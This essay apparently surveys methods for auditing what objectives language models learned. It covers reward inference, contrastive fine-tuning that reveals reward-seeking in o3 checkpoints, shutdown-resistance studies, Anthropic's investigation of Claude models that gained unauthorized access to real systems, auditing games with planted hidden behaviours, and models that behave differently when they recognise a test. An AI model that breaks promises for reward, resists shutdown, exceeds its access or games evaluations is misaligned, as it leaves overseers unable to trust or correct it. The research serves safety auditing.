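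Bou and colleagues try to measure how much ambiguity remains. They trained language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward, and then tried to recover the reward from the models' outputs. For each prompt they paired a completion o⁺ from the trained model with a completion o⁻ from the original model. They assumed that the reward R is a weighted sum of numerical features of the text, and that

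P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α[R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)]))

where α sets how sharply preferences follow rewards. If α is 1, a difference in reward of 2.2 gives a probability of 0.9. Starting from a broad prior over the weights, they updated it in five rounds of data, and the posterior narrowed in every round.

They then retrained the original model with the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model wrote repetitive, broken text that avoided toxic words. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did.

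The retraining is better evidence than the narrowing, because a posterior over weights can also narrow around a wrong answer if the true reward isn't a weighted sum of those features. But the researchers could judge the retraining only by comparing it with the true reward, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have. The method also did less well when the true reward was a score for helpfulness, a vaguer objective. The inferred reward then ranked about 73% of the pairs correctly, even with an 8-billion-parameter model.

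### Rival objectives across checkpoints

A language model trained by reinforcement learning gets its rewards from a grader, an automated process that scores its outputs. The grader usually rewards what the developers intend, and in those cases the objectives "do what the developers intend" and "do what the grader rewards" predict the same behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to make their predictions differ.

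They took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, one aimed at capabilities and without safety training, and made two copies of each. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers in which the grader rewards completing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy got documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor:

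| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed the leadership's wishes would have a negative gap, and one indifferent to both those wishes and the grader's rewards would have a gap near zero. The late checkpoint therefore fits "do what the grader rewards" much better than the alternatives, and the early one fits it weakly. The size of the gap is easier to interpret than either percentage. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its level before fine-tuning, probably because they all made honesty more prominent.

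The documents had to set two authorities against each other. In a preliminary version, they described only one authority's preference, and behavior shifted by about the same amount whichever authority it was, even in models trained to please a particular one. The models' written reasoning showed why. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership would endorse the law and adopted the style, so following the law and following the leadership again predicted the same choice.

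Højmark and colleagues ran the same comparison with neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code, across 14 coding evaluations. The average gap in the grader's favor grew over the training run. The gap between other pairs of authorities stayed comparatively flat, so the checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

They also tested the measure on three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained, one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favored the authority that the version had been trained to please. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a further account of the work, describes two models that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests for reward. The gap grew from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b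 but changed far less in Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view of how strongly each model had taken up cheating.

These are good controls, but the method alters the model it measures, and the researchers can't rule out that some feature of the documents favored one authority. They limit their claim to the kinds of task they tested. The comparison of promises covers two checkpoints from a single run, too few to show when the change happened.

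Counting a worrying behavior at each checkpoint is easier than testing for an objective, but it reveals less about the objective. Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different goals give a system reason to do the same things, such as gaining resources. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tracked such behavior in the open model OLMo-3 through its later training, using 76 tasks. The share of outputs showing it rose early in training, then fell to 22% at step 800, 17% at step 1,375 and 12% in the final release, below where it began. An audit of one checkpoint would have missed the rise or the fall. But if many goals predict such behavior, observing it can't show which of them a model has. The drop from 17% to 12% also amounts to only four tasks.

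### Explaining real conduct

Disputes about why a model did something often depend on a prediction that no one has tested. Several language models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism while working on a task, which could be self-preservation or a misreading of which instruction took priority. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro by stating in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority. A model acting to preserve itself should still have resisted at least sometimes, but Gemini stopped resisting.

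*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Clearer and stronger instructions changed behavior in these trials too. But models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Ambiguity about priorities doesn't obviously predict this difference, so the DeepMind result may not explain every model's behavior.

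*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers a harder case, in which four Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In July, Anthropic described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. In September, it replaced that explanation with two others, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing) and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

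The main test was to edit a transcript, rerun the model from the edit and see whether its actions changed. If Claude Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation, evidence that its surroundings were real should have stopped it. At one decision point, such evidence raised the share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with the attack stayed at about 45%.

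When told outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never took its original course of action, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A model wholly indifferent to reality should have ignored that statement too. The results best fit a model that discounts evidence against its plan until the evidence is conclusive.

Another comparison supports this reading. When separate instances of Mythos 5 were shown each piece of output from the incident on its own, they classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified the systems as real for only 1% of its actions. The model could recognize the evidence, but the surrounding context suppressed that ability.

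For Claude Opus 4.7, which had written that its target was a real company, Anthropic considered a different explanation, that the model believed it had permission. The edits changed how often it acted against the target:

| Change to the transcript | Reruns with action against the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% |
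| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence about permission changed the model's behavior a lot, while evidence that the situation was real didn't change it. Anthropic concludes that the model's actions appeared to depend on a belief that it was authorized. The table doesn't quite establish that, because a model that had never considered permission but stops when told to would behave the same way. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this explanation, since the model questioned ownership or authorization in only 1.5% of reruns and, when asked who had granted permission, always conceded that nobody had.

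Anthropic also used checkpoints to test whether the biased reasoning arose because training directly rewarded it. If so, it should have become more common as training went on. In the training runs of five models, the rate of mild cases stayed roughly flat or fell. In a separate stress test of Claude Opus 5, the average score, on a scale where 10 is the most biased, fell from 4.4 early in training to 1.7 late. Anthropic found no single root cause.

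Most of these numbers come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, in which other language models classified the outputs. The reruns start in the middle of a transcript, so the model's earlier actions are still in its context and may make it more likely to continue. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate the incidents.

### Audits with a planted answer

In an auditing game, researchers plant a hidden objective or habit in a model and ask an auditor to find it. Because they know what they planted, they can check the auditor's explanation against the truth, which nobody can do with a real incident. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. According to Højmark and colleagues, Marks's team fine-tuned a model on documents about what reward models prefer, and the model's behavior then followed those supposed preferences.

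Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, extended the game to 56 models. They planted 14 behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two ways of planting each behavior and two ways of training the model not to admit it. The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right:

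| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| As above, plus another model that writes varied openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behavior. The better method found up to 87% of behaviors planted through documents that described them, but gained little on models trained on example conversations. A high score on one kind of planted behavior is therefore weak evidence that an auditor would find a behavior that arose by accident.

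The auditor in this game has to produce the list of candidates. A list of ten guesses that includes the right one is useful, but the auditor would still have to test them by looking for situations in which they predict different things. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) separates proposing differences from testing them. A language model reads about 20 pairs of responses from two models and proposes a difference between the models. A statistical test then checks the proposal on held-out responses, with a correction that keeps the expected share of false findings to 5%. The two models could be successive checkpoints.

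In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to behaviors that nobody planted. An AI agent finds something odd in a model's responses, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find out what causes it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing a function randomNum(max, min) and wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The model might be unable to follow the arithmetic, or the names "max" and "min" might mislead it. Renaming them "a" and "b", which leaves the arithmetic unchanged, reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

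Karvonen and colleagues also gave a predicting agent three tools that read a model's internal activity. None helped it predict which edits would change the behavior, though the same kinds of tools had helped in games with planted behaviors.

### What is lost outside small tasks

Researchers can compute exactly what 2-Gen outputs for a Markov chain, but they have no such formula for "be helpful." An auditor has to judge what a helpful model would do, and auditors may disagree, so a probability like 0.9 is partly invented. Auditors can reduce this problem by relying only on the direction of a change, as with the grader gap. They can also train a model with a known objective and use its behavior as the prediction, much as Raventós and colleagues used a trained transformer when they had no formula for Laplace tasks.

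Predicting a model's choices from its objective also requires knowing its beliefs. Mythos 5's conduct could have come from an acceptable objective and a false belief about its surroundings, or from a worse objective and a true belief. This problem arises less often with game-playing agents, because the designers know everything on the screen.

The training distribution is usually unknown as well. Langosco and colleagues knew that the coin had always been at the right-hand end, so they knew to move it. An auditor of a commercial model rarely knows which cues always occurred together in training, and so can't work out where the intended objective and a proxy would lead to different behavior. The auditor also can't be sure that a test situation is new. If training covered something similar, a good result may show only that the model learned the right response to that case.

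Finally, a model may act differently when it recognizes a test. Højmark and colleagues saw models identify a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and choose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted. This is partly why the researchers instilled beliefs through fine-tuning instead of stating them in the prompt. Suppose a model follows the intended objective in tests it recognizes and a proxy everywhere else. Three such tests would still yield odds of 729 to 1 for the intended objective, even though the model would follow the proxy after release.

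Anthropic ran into a related problem when it rebuilt the incidents as simulations. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in these tests. A careful model that correctly believed it was in a simulation might therefore act the same way as a reckless model that believed this because it was convenient.

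### The case for and against

The argument for using the method in audits is that it tests an explanation against a prediction that could fail. Anthropic's July account, which relied on what the models had written about their situation, failed such a test when the models in an experiment did not behave as it predicted. The comparison can also be cheap. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation at one or two dollars. Højmark and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the comparison on checkpoints, because a model that seeks reward may be hard to correct once its behavior under grading looks right.

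The argument against relying on this kind of audit is that passing it is weak evidence that a model learned the intended objective. The intended objective and a good proxy agree almost everywhere, so a model can match the intended objective on thousands of tests that couldn't distinguish the two. Someone has to think of the proxy and build a situation where the two predict different behavior. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tested a model on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted targets, and its pre-release audits gave no warning of misconduct this severe.

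An auditor can therefore act on a clear failure more confidently than on a pass. The late o3 checkpoint's 78-point gap is good evidence that its honesty depended on what it thought the grader rewarded. A gap of zero would have counted against reward-seeking on that task, but it would not have shown that the model shared its developers' objective.
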